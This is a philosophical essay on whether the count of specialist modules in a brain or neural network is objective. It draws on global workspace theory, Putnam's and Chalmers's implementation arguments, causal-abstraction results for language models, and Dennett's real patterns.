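# Is the number of modules in a neural system a fact about the system or a choice of the analyst?

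## What it means to ask how many specialists a network has

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory as an account of consciousness in the 1980s, and neuroscientists, chiefly Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, later developed it into a theory of the brain. In outline, the theory is that a mind contains many specialized processors, or specialists, that run unconsciously and in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them.

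Anyone counting the specialists in a brain or an artificial network has to say where one ends and the next begins. This requires a carving, which is a division of the system into parts. Most systems can be carved in many ways. The carving problem is whether anything in the system itself makes one carving better than the rest, or whether the choice comes from the analyst and what they want to know.

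### The theory, part by part

Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021) recall in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* that the term "global workspace" comes from artificial intelligence, where it meant a fleeting memory through which large collections of specialized programs could work on one problem together. Baars (1988) applied the idea to the mind in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. He later described the puzzle behind it as a mismatch of scale in *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (1997). A person can follow only one of two stories spoken at the same time, and can hold about seven unrelated items in mind. Yet the brain contains a vast number of nets, each specialized in a task such as analysing visual shapes or maintaining body temperature, and most of them run at once.

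*A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) describes a small simulation that combines specialists with a limited-capacity workspace in which patterns of activity compete. The task was the Stroop test, in which someone sees a word such as "red" printed in green and has to name the ink. The specialists were three banks of four units, one each for colour words, ink colours and naming responses. Direct links ran from each input unit to the matching name, and the links from the words were stronger because people read words more often than they name colours. These links were enough for reading the word, but naming the ink when the word conflicted with it also required the workspace. At first the network kept reading the word and failed. Then, for about thirty trials, patterns of workspace activity competed, each replacing the last,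 until the network settled on one that amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units. The workspace has limited capacity because its units connect so widely that only one pattern can be active at a time.

That leaves broadcast and how the rest of the system uses it. Dehaene (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, illustrates this with a fuel warning light. In a car, one program can register the low tank while the other programs carry on without that information. A driver who notices the light can remember it, plan a stop and mention it to a passenger. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, list the uses as perceptual categorization, long-term memory, evaluation and intentional action. They explain a person's ability to report conscious content by the workspace's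 connections to motor and language circuits.

The competition and the broadcast both assume that the modules can be counted. Competition requires at least two competitors, and "available to all" means little until someone specifies what the modules are. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) lists four conditions for the theory. The first is "multiple specialised systems" able to operate in parallel, and the third is that the workspace makes its information available to all modules. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), a plan for building a workspace out of artificial networks, requires N specialized modules, with N ≥ 2.

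Engineers who build such a system choose N. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), for example, the specialists that write to the workspace and receive its contents are components of the design. No one designed the brain, and counts of its specialists vary. In their 1998 paper, Dehaene and colleagues give single cortical areas, such as the visual areas V1 and V4, as examples of processors, but a page later they list five major categories of processor (perception, motor control, long-term memory, evaluation and attention). Dehaene and Naccache note that neuroscientists have found specialized circuits at several spatial scales, from columns of cells tuned to the orientation of an edge to whole areas that respond to faces. The number of specialists in the cortex therefore depends on whether one counts categories, areas or columns. *The evolutionary origins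 of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* notes that the 1998 paper did not discuss why there should be five categories, or whether the five are exhaustive and free of overlap.

The exact number of specialists may not matter much for a human brain. There is more than one whether we count five or five hundred, and the theory's predictions about brain activity do not depend on which count we use. The number matters for a system that one person could reasonably describe as many processors and another as a single processor, because the theory's first condition holds under the first description and fails under the second.

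### Four units

The smallest useful case has four units, A, B, C and D. The strength of a link is how far a change in one unit moves the other. The A–B and C–D links have strength 1, and the four cross links (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) each have strength w. The value of w is 0.01 in the tight setting and 0.5 in the loose setting.

Someone who tracks each unit's activity from moment to moment will describe four processors. Someone who notices that, in the tight setting, about 98 per cent of each unit's link strength goes to its partner (1 out of 1.02) will describe two, A–B and C–D, and will predict either pair quite well while ignoring the other. Someone who only feeds signals into the whole and reads off the result will describe one. All three describe the same wires, and none of them is wrong. These are three of the fifteen ways to divide four units, which include odd ones such as pairing A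 with C and B with D.

The case for two modules is weaker in the loose setting. Each unit has a link of strength 1 to its partner and one of strength 0.5 to each of the other two units, so half of its total link strength goes outside the pair.

"How many modules?" combines three questions. The first is where the boundaries lie. Dividing four units into A–B and C–D conflicts with dividing them into A–C and B–D, even though both divisions give two pairs. The second is the grain, meaning the level of detail in space, in time or in the number of states distinguished. Two pairs and four single units differ in grain without conflicting, since each pair contains two of the units. The five categories and the many cortical areas of the 1998 paper may well be related in the same way. The third is when the system is described, because the answer can change over time. Dehaene and Naccache hold that the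 contours of the workspace fluctuate as different circuits join it and drop out.

The remaining question is what each part does. Two people can agree that A–B is a part but disagree about its job, or think it has two jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) notes that a given piece of brain circuitry could serve more than one cognitive function.

People use the word "module" both for a part with a boundary, meaning that it interacts more within itself than with the rest, and for a part that does a distinct job. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a modular system in the first sense, by strong connections inside subsystems and weak ones between them, and then adds that modules are typically specialized, which is the second sense. We can identify modules from the wires among A, B, C and D only in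 the first sense. To identify them in the second, we would have to know what goes in and what comes out.

Salatiello also offers a formal definition for machine learning. A model f is modular, with M modules, if one can rewrite it as

f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x)),

where each m is a module and φ combines their outputs. Taken alone, this is far too generous to settle a count. Any f at all passes with M = 1: let the single module be f, and let φ hand on the result. Any f also passes with as many modules as it has inputs, if each module merely copies one input and φ does the work. The definition needs some limit on what φ and the modules may be, and the choice of limit is where the carving problem comes back in.

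Researchers usually try to find out what a part does by interfering with it. One of the two main procedures is ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. Suppose a lamp drives A and B, a buzzer drives C and D, and a read-out attached to all four shows which of the two is on. If A and B are silenced, the read-out should no longer show when the lamp is on, but it should still show when the buzzer is on. Neuropsychologists reason the same way from brain damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system functionally dissociable when damage can impair it with little or no effect on others, and cites people who lose the ability to recognize faces but are otherwise cognitively normal. Ablation can mislead, because the rest of the network may never normally encounter a silent part.

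An interchange intervention avoids this by overwriting a part's activity with the activity it had on another input. Suppose we run the network with the lamp on and record A and B, then run it with the lamp off and the buzzer on, writing the recorded values into A and B. If the read-out now shows both lamp and buzzer, the pair carries the information about the lamp in a form that the read-out uses. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, use a related method on models that answer questions about pictures. They alter an internal representation of a concept and check whether the answer changes.

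Both procedures begin with a group of units that the experimenter picks. With four units, one can try all fourteen groups smaller than the whole. If overwriting A alone works as well as overwriting A and B, that suggests the pair is the wrong part. In a large network nobody can try every group, so the result depends heavily on the experimenter's first guess about how to divide the network.

### Four views of the carving problem

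On the single-carving view, the system's causal structure fixes one correct set of modules. In the tight setting, the network would have exactly two modules, and a person who counted four would be counting parts of modules.

According to the plural-carvings view, a system can have several equally real carvings, and which ones it has is a fact about the system. On this view, the two pairs and the four single units both qualify, but grouping A with C and B with D does not, and this would be true even if nobody had ever looked.

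On the explanandum-relative view, the facts fix a network's modules only after someone has chosen an explanandum, the phenomenon that an explanation is meant to explain. For example, the network has two modules if we want to explain why the loss of A and B spares the reading of the buzzer, but its modules are single units if we want to explain why A's activity fades when B falls silent. Philosophers who study mechanistic explanation have developed versions of this view.

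The remaining view is conventionalism, which holds that analysts choose whichever division is convenient and that nothing in the system makes one division better than another. Grouping A with B and C with D makes the system easier to predict, but a conventionalist will say that this is a fact about the effort of prediction rather than the system.

The plural-carvings and explanandum-relative views are easy to confuse, since both let two people give different counts and both be right. They disagree about whether a network has real carvings before anyone asks a question about it. A pluralist thinks it does, and that a question only selects among them.

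Raising w is a problem for everyone except the conventionalist. Someone who defends a single correct division can say that the loose network has one module, or that it still has two. But as w increases smoothly from 0.01 to 0.5, the count has to jump somewhere, and the defender has to explain why it jumps there. Pluralists similarly have to explain why they remove the pairs from their list or keep them.

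A count of modules can be relative to our interests without being made up. Similarly, a church may stand left of a bridge when seen from the south bank of a river and right of it when seen from the north bank. Someone on the south bank who says "right" is mistaken, even if they want the church to be on the right. Once we choose a viewpoint, the positions of the church and the bridge determine the answer. Dehaene and Naccache borrow a test from the philosopher John Searle, under which a body of knowledge is "epistemically objective" if people can verify it independently of the experimenters' attitudes or preferences. A count of modules can pass that test if the analyst states what the count is meant to explain.

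### Why consciousness makes the question harder

If the number of parts depends on the question being asked, that is a small problem for an anatomist but may be a large one for a theory of consciousness.

1. Whether a system is conscious does not depend on anyone's explanatory interests.
2. A system is conscious only if it has specialists.
3. So whether a system has specialists does not depend on anyone's explanatory interests either.

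The first premise is close to common sense. A patient in surgery either feels the incision or does not, and a change in the surgeon's interests does not alter that. The second premise is the theory itself, read as an account of what any system needs to be conscious. Dehaene reads it that way when he calls consciousness a computational property that machines could also have.

Strictly, the premises imply something weaker than line 3. Whether a system is conscious doesn't depend on what anyone wants to explain, so a conscious system has specialists regardless of the question being asked. But the number could still vary with the question, two for one purpose and five for another, as long as it never drops below two. The premises imply nothing about specialists in a system that is not conscious, because they make specialists necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. A stronger conclusion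 requires the further premise that specialists, together with competition, a workspace and broadcast, are sufficient for consciousness. Then, in a network that has the other three, the presence of specialists determines whether the network is conscious, so their presence cannot depend on the analyst's interests.

A critic could reject the first premise. Dehaene and Naccache allow that "consciousness" may split into several theoretical constructs, as "warmth" split into temperature and heat. The answer to "is it conscious?" would then depend on which construct the speaker had in mind. This seems a weak objection to the claim that the relevant facts are independent of us, because neither temperature nor heat depends on our interests. A more thorough critic would have to say that there is no fact about the patient's pain apart from somebody's purposes in describing it, which is hard to accept.

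The second premise is easier to challenge. The theory may be false, or it may be true only of something narrower. Dehaene restricts his lecture to conscious access, meaning contents a person can report, and he acknowledges that Ned Block, Victor Lamme and others believe in experience without reportability. Specialists might then be necessary for access but irrelevant to experience. A critic could also treat talk of specialists as convenient shorthand for some other property that actually matters. Baars and Franklin (2003) assume that the brain "can be viewed as" a collection of specialized networks, and that wording at least allows this reading.

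One can also accept the argument and keep the explanandum-relative view. "Left of the bridge as seen from the south bank" does not depend on where anyone stands, because the description already includes the viewpoint. Similarly, "has specialists, relative to the explanation of consciousness" might be a plain fact about a brain, with the theory fixing the explanandum. This reply fails if the phenomenon to be explained is the broadcasting of information to many specialists, since we would have to identify the specialists before there was anything to explain. The reply is stronger if people can identify the phenomenon without first dividing the brain into parts. Subjective reports are a candidate, and Dehaene and Naccache take them as the primary data that a science of consciousness has to explain.

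## Can a rock be divided into any parts we like?

If any system could be divided in any way at all, the number of modules would be the analyst's choice. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam tried to prove that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. He grouped the object's states after the fact, and the same method works for dividing an object into parts.

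Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, his own earlier view that to have a mind is to run the right program. If a rock runs every program, it runs that one too, and the view implies that the rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that the view is false.

### Putnam's proof

These programs are inputless finite automata. Each has a finite list of formal states and a rule that determines which state follows which. For example, an automaton might have two states, A and B, where A leads to B and B leads to A. Starting from A, it runs A, B, A, B over four steps.

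Putnam assumes that a rock watched for four minutes is never in the same total physical state twice, where a total state is a complete description of the rock's physical make-up. He assumes this because radiation and gravity from some natural clock keep reaching the rock and changing it slightly. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts the assumption, because Putnam's result would be striking even if it held only for objects that never repeat a state.

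Let s1 be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, and let s2, s3 and s4 be the sets for the next three minutes. These sets do not overlap, because no total state recurs. Let a be "s1 or s3" and b be "s2 or s4". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, which matches the automaton's run if we map a to A and b to B. Putnam adds that a causes b, because someone who knew the laws of nature and every influence on the rock could work out each minute's state from the one before.

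The same recipe works for any other inputless automaton. Programmers work hard to find faster ways of factoring large numbers, but Shagrir (2022) points out in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that if Putnam is right, a rock already runs both the slow and the fast method at once.

John Searle made a similar claim in 1990 about a wall, which he said runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. He gave no detailed proof, and he required the wall to be big enough. His version is closer to the carving problem because he appealed to structure inside the object, whereas Putnam used only states of the whole. Searle concluded that syntax, a program's formal structure, is "essentially an observer-relative notion". Both arguments assume that an object runs a program whenever some mapping makes their states match. *Computation in Context* (2024) grants that this assumption is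 attractively simple but reports that most philosophers reject it.

### Two registers in one rock

An analyst can divide the rock into parts by grouping its four states in two different ways and treating each grouping as a register that holds a 0 or a 1.

| Minute | State of the rock | Left register | Right register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | s2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | s3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | s4 | 1 | 1 |

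The rock is now counting from 0 to 3 in binary. The right register flips every minute, and the left one flips whenever the right one has just held a 1. So the rock apparently has two modules, and the right one influences the left.

We could also have let the left register hold 0 in s1 and 1 in the other three states. It would then switch to 1 after a minute and stay there whatever the right register did, and the rock would have two modules that never interact. With a longer history and more groupings, we could give the same rock ten specialists and a workspace that broadcasts to all ten.

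### What Chalmers requires of a part

Chalmers replies that Putnam matched the rock to one run of the automaton but needed to match it to the automaton's rule. Something that implements "A leads to B" must go into B whenever it is in A, however it got there. The rock doesn't do this. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock would have been slightly cooler and perhaps in none of the four states. Putnam's all-knowing observer can predict s2 only by knowing what will hit the rock during the second minute. Many automata also have states that a particular run never visits, and Putnam's grouping gives those states no physical counterpart.

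Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a weaker claim: over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, the sequence of states it goes through on one run. A related worry, which Chalmers credits to Tim Maudlin, is that a connection carrying no signal can hardly affect what someone is feeling now. That worry has some force against theories of consciousness, but a trace is not enough to establish that a system has modules. We find modules by asking what would happen if we silenced or overwrote a part, and we can't learn that from a record of one run. A global workspace theorist who thinks consciousness requires specialist modules therefore has to accept that unused connections can matter to it.

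Chalmers himself shows that the demand for counterfactuals is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we can pair the clock's successive states with the automaton's run from its starting state. With the dial at 2, we can pair them with a run from a state that the first run missed, and we can add further dial settings until every state of the automaton has a counterpart. The object then reliably follows the automaton's whole rule. So anything with a clock and a dial runs every inputless automaton, and marks on a rock could serve as the dial.

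The trick is harder when the system takes inputs, but adding an input memory, a component that records every input so far, makes it possible again. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine is given a dial and an input memory, it counts as running the prime test, because its record of inputs determines which state the tester would have reached. Although nothing in the machine tests for primes, all the counterfactuals hold.

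Chalmers's solution is to use combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components. A rule determines each component's next value from the current values of the others and any input. An object implements such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a distinct physical region and the rule holds for every combination of values. The rock's registers fail this test because each is a fact about the whole rock, so nobody can change the left register without changing the right one.

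The requirement of distinct regions is the most important one here. Chalmers shows that without it, any object that runs an ordinary automaton also runs the corresponding combinatorial one. We can define "the left register holds 0" to mean that the whole object is in one of the states in which that register ought to hold 0, which is how the table got its registers.

Some fakes are still possible. For example, three regions could each record the full contents of all three at every step. Every combination would then leave a unique record, so the grouping trick would work again. But the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers doubts that any physically possible system works like this. He would still like to exclude such systems in principle, perhaps by requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each transition,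 but he leaves the details open.

### Do distinct regions already assume a carving?

A critic might say that Chalmers has assumed what was in dispute, since he has to divide an object into regions before he can say what computation it runs. He admits the requirement to use regions may seem somewhat arbitrary, and he describes a case where it is too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, a variable's value can move to wherever there is free space, so no fixed region holds it, but the variable still seems to be a good component. He thinks a weaker independence condition might be enough, though he doesn't supply one.

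I think the critic is about half right.

The requirement doesn't specify which regions to use, so it allows more than one way of dividing the system. It does assume that parts are places, because physical influences travel from place to place, and an experimenter can change one region and observe the effects in others.

But independence alone could favour parts that are not places, as the four-unit example shows. Suppose the units are otherwise alike and each responds in proportion to the signals on its links. C and D then affect A and B equally, so the difference between A's activity and B's does not depend on C or D. That difference, the difference between C and D, the total for all four units, and the difference between the two pairs' totals never influence one another, whether w is 0.01 or 0.5. If a part were just whatever varies independently of the rest, these four quantities would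 be better parts than the units. Chalmers's requirement excludes them because each is spread over several places.

### Limits on grouping

Other replies restrict which states we may lump together. Shagrir reports that Jack Copeland, for example, forbids labels chosen after the event. Putnam's grouping breaks this rule, because "s1 or s3" tells us nothing about whether the rock will be in a or b in the fifth minute. Whoever extends the grouping has to look at the rock first and then choose the label that fits. (Whether a pattern is real only if it helps someone predict is a question that philosophers also discuss apart from computation.)

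In *Online Papers*, Peter Godfrey-Smith says his 2009 article "Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism" discusses and extends the arguments of Putnam, Searle and others. In his new argument, he grants that a bucket of water doesn't behave like a person. He distinguishes a control system from a transducer layer, which turns outside events into internal signals and internal states into movements. If we may group states freely, the inside of any sufficiently complex object can count as a human control system, and the bucket lacks only the right transducers. Few functionalists would accept this conclusion.

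Chalmers's combinatorial automata might seem to block this, but he and Godfrey-Smith disagree about what implementing one requires. On Chalmers's reading, every physical state that counts as a value of one component has to work properly with every physical state that counts as a value of another. Godfrey-Smith objects that this is too strong for anything that ages, because it would require a brain to function with one part as it was in childhood and the rest as it is in old age.

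His own solution is to allow a grouping only if the grouped states are physically similar. Functionalists usually say it doesn't matter what a state is made of, as long as it plays the right role, so they would have to give up some of that independence. Chalmers had already doubted that any objective line between natural and unnatural groupings could solve the problem. Similarity comes in degrees, so there may well be no sharp line, but we don't need one to reject the grouping of s1 with s3, which have nothing in common that distinguishes them from s2 and s4.

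Shagrir's survey also covers replies that appeal to meaning or use. They hold that an object runs a program only if its states represent something or the program serves some function. Shagrir himself defends a semantic account. But if what a state represents depends on who is using the system, then which program the system runs again depends on the analyst's interests, which is a problem for a theory of consciousness.

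### The same trick in a neural network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for artificial networks. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network's activity, then performs interchange interventions on both. If the network's outputs change in the same way as the algorithm's, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

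The part can be a set of new coordinates instead of a set of units. An alignment map, which is a reversible function, translates a layer's activity into these coordinates. Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the units as they are. A linear map rotates or reflects the axes, so a part can be a direction spread over many units. A non-linear map, which is a small neural network, can also bend and fold the space.

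Their theorem is that if any map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps, with at least one to spare in each layer.
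5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption makes each layer much like Chalmers's input memory. Each layer's activity identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can extract from that activity any value the algorithm would have computed from the input. Under the third assumption, the map can also turn an altered value back into activity that produces the answer the algorithm requires. All the interventions therefore succeed, just as all the counterfactuals held for the machine that never tested for primes.

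Sutter and colleagues also trained some of these maps, since an existence proof might not matter if nobody could find them. In one task, a small three-layer network received four vectors and had to output "true" if the first two matched and the last two matched, or if neither pair matched. Under linear maps, the proposed algorithms fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which would suggest that the relevant variables are in the early layers. Under non-linear maps that difference disappeared, and two of the three algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The third algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed at about 50 per cent under every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it. With the most complex map, even a network with random weights matched an algorithm on over 80 per cent of interventions.

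In the experiments on language models, the models had to complete sentences in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". The Pythia models tested had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for the task with models of every size, and reached 100 per cent on models with random weights. These models do not satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption. They could not do the task, so the ability must have come from the map, which the researchers had trained to produce the right answers.

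When the maps were restricted to linear ones, they came close to a perfect match in the 410-million-parameter model only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's own performance. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they may also learn some of the task themselves. There is also evidence that networks encode some things non-linearly, so a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss parts that are really there. Language models, for example, seem to represent the days of the week on a circle. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a strict limit on the maps may hide real structure, while a loose one finds structure in noise. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit between the two.

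Testing on new cases is a more promising restriction. The learned map did badly when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences, which is the same fault Putnam's grouping had in the fifth minute. But the maps did generalize to new examples in the other experiments, so a researcher also has to decide how different the new cases should be.

### What the arguments establish

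Putnam, Searle and Sutter and colleagues give good reason to think that a match between labels and states is too easy to produce to count as structure, even when the match extends to counterfactuals. They do not establish that the number of modules is a matter of convention, because that would require every acceptable division to be as easy to produce as the rock's registers. The registers fail if we require parts to be in distinct places, to be separately alterable, and to have labels fixed before the test. The trained maps fail if we require parts to be sets of units, or if we test the maps on sufficiently new cases.

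These restrictions still allow more than one description of a system. Chalmers expects a brain to implement many automata, depending on which part we look at and in how much detail, and he thinks a computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs might have two minds. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories designed to block Putnam's conclusion are still compatible with the weaker conclusion that a single system implements several complex automata at once.

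In the four-unit example, all fifteen divisions satisfy the restrictions. Pairing A with B and C with D puts the parts in distinct places and supports every counterfactual, but so does pairing A with C and B with D. The first pairing must be better because of the strengths of the links, which none of these restrictions involves.

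## Patterns in the Game of Life and when a part is real

Link strengths matter for prediction. In the tight setting, someone who wants to know what A will do next can watch B and ignore C and D, whereas watching C instead would help almost not at all. Does this make A–B a real part of the network, or only a convenient one? The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up a similar question about beliefs in *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that beliefs are real in roughly the way that patterns in data are real, and illustrated this with two much simpler cases, a grid of cells and a page of dots.

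### Predicting a glider

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells. Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. Time advances in steps, called generations, and a cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, whatever it was before. With any other number, it will be off.

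A glider consists of five live cells: a row of three, a fourth just above the right end of the row, and a fifth one row higher, above the middle. After one generation, two of these cells have died and two others have become live. After four generations, the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right.

Suppose we want to know where the glider will be after 400 generations. We can treat it as a single object, divide 400 by 4, and answer that it will be 100 cells along the diagonal. If we work with individual cells instead, we have to update the grid 400 times, which means counting neighbours 10,000 times even if we check only the 25 cells in and around the glider. Both methods give the same answer as long as nothing is in the way. But a stray live cell can destroy the glider, and only the cell-by-cell method is sure to predict that.

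Dennett extends the example to an arrangement of about 10¹³ cells that works as a general-purpose computer and plays chess against itself. Anyone who knows this can predict how the grid will change, with some risk of error, by working out a good chess move. The alternative is to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations.

A glider is an odd part because after eight generations it occupies none of the cells it started in. Ladyman writes in *Patterns All The Way Up* that gliders persist only structurally. They resemble a variable that moves around a computer's memory, which was a problem for Chalmers's requirement that parts be fixed regions.

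### Bars under noise

Dennett's other case gives an exact test. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots, using a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. The program also added noise by switching some dots between black and white, from 1 per cent in the clearest frame to 50 per cent in the noisiest.

Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a shorter message might give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is substantially shorter than the series.

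The table shows roughly how many bits the exceptions take, not counting the bits for the rule. The third column uses ten bits to give the position of each exception. The last column is for an efficient code, which uses very few bits for dots that follow the rule. If p is the share of dots that are exceptions, this code takes about 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

| Noise | Exceptions | Bits to list positions | Bits in an efficient code |
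|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

With 10 per cent noise, a list of positions is already as long as the frame. The bars still meet Dennett's criterion, which requires only that some shorter description exists. With 33 per cent noise, the efficient code saves 77 bits, so the bars meet the criterion only if their rule takes fewer than 77 bits to state. With 50 per cent noise, the code saves nothing. Dennett knows that the same program made that frame, but he does not think this puts a pattern in it. By the same reasoning, an engineer's plan to give a network two modules doesn't show that the finished network has two.

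### Jones and Brown place bets

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones predicts from the plain bars and accepts many errors. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise. He errs only 5 per cent of the time, but each prediction takes him much longer. Brown says that his pattern is the real one. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich because he can place more bets. According to Dennett, no further fact makes one of them right. Which pattern is preferable depends on how much errors cost and how much calculation a person can do.

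This claim is easy to accept when Brown's pattern only adds detail to Jones's. Dennett also applies it to two people who interpret the beliefs of a woman called Ella in conflicting ways. Both predict her behavior well over the long run, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself, and each is sometimes right. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs.

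Even so, some patterns are better than others. If a third gambler has a system that takes more work than Brown's and makes more errors than Jones's, neither Brown nor Jones has reason to switch to it. The data determine which systems make the fewest errors for a given amount of work, and which of those a person should use depends on their circumstances.

### The four units as a betting problem

We can now say when to treat a group of units as one part: when doing so makes prediction cheaper at a stated error. Suppose that each unit's next activity is the sum of the signals it receives, that each signal is the sender's activity times the strength of the link, and that all activities currently lie between −1 and 1. A's next activity is then

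B + wC + wD.

Predicting all four units exactly takes twelve signals, three for each unit. Treating A–B and C–D as separate parts takes only four, and the error for any unit is at most 2w, which is 0.02 in the tight setting and 1 in the loose setting. In the loose setting, the error can be as large as the whole signal from the unit's partner. Pairing A with C and B with D also takes four signals, but the error can reach 1.01 even in the tight setting. The link strengths therefore make the first pairing better, which the requirements of distinct regions and working counterfactuals could not do.

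This also helps explain what happens as w rises. The pairs' error grows smoothly, and there is no special value at which they stop being parts. Someone who can tolerate an error of 0.1 may use them until w passes 0.05. The count jumps there because of the tolerance, which we can state explicitly.

Of the four views, the plural-carvings view fits Dennett's criterion best. In the tight setting, both the two pairs and the four single units meet the criterion, because using the pairs takes less work and using the single units is exact. There is therefore no single correct division. The conventional view is wrong too, because people who used the A–C pairing would predict badly, however convenient they found it. Dennett does let the observer choose a pattern, but the observer is choosing among patterns that already exist.

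### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is in. Mathematicians make this precise by using a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x on a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. The invariance theorem then puts a limit on how much the choice of machine matters. For any two standard universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

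|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This is because U can run the shortest program for V if it is preceded by a program that makes U simulate V. The simulation program has the same length whatever the data are, so the shortest program for U is longer than the shortest program for V by at most that length. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

But c may be larger than the record. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, describes a machine with one record built into it. If its input begins with 1, it prints that record. If its input begins with 0, it drops the 0 and runs the rest as a normal machine would. A completely random frame can then have a one-bit description, while the description of every other frame grows by only one bit.

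Dennett had considered a simpler trick, giving each of his six frames a one-letter name. He replied that a system able to name every possible frame would need names as long as the frames. This reply doesn't rule out Petersen's machine, which can describe every frame but has a short name for only one. Petersen suggests using a very small universal machine, which has no room for a stored record. He also compares complexity to velocity, which is relative to a frame of reference but is not a matter of opinion once someone has stated the frame of reference.

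These replies exclude the worst cheats, but they don't settle close cases. Two small machines might need 60 and 90 bits to state the rule for the bars, and would then give different answers about the frame with 33 per cent noise. A longer record helps more, because each extra row of bars adds to the saving without lengthening the rule, so the saving eventually exceeds the difference between any two given languages. The same is true of a network whose pairs keep predicting well. However, no record is long enough to settle the question for every language at once, because someone can always build that record into a new machine.

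*Really Real Patterns* (Millhouse, 2022) instead measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If a system has a pattern in a strong sense, a short program can compute the interpretation. Conversely, according to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute, the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. This criterion handles Putnam's rock well. Reading the rock as counting in binary requires a dictionary with a new entry for every minute, whereas one short rule is enough to find a glider anywhere on the grid. What counts as short still depends on the language, but a dictionary that grows for as long as the rock exists will eventually be long in any language fixed in advance.

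### Useful to whom?

Another worry is that a test based on prediction makes what is real depend on the predictor. We chose how much error to tolerate, and we chose to predict the units' activity one step ahead rather than, say, the heat they give off.

Ladyman replies to the worry about interests that the world determines which purposes a description will serve. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell defined a material particle as a body so small that, for the purposes of an investigation, the distances between its parts don't matter, so a planet is a particle for some purposes. But classical mechanics won't work for electrons, whatever anyone's purposes are. Ladyman also points out that the number of tectonic plates depends on how geologists define a plate, although everybody agrees about the major ones. Counts of specialists in the brain could turn out the same way.

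This reply works for the tolerated error, because a list of the best descriptions at every level of error doesn't depend on anyone's tolerance. It works less well for the choice of data. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, note that anyone can make a random string a real pattern in a data set by writing it out twice. They therefore require data that come from the world, but leave open what exactly that excludes. Recordings of a brain's activity and of its temperature both come from the world, and they may favour different parts. The criterion doesn't decide between two responses to this. Someone who holds the explanandum-relative view can say that choosing between the recordings is choosing what to explain, while a pluralist has to say that both sets of parts were there all along.

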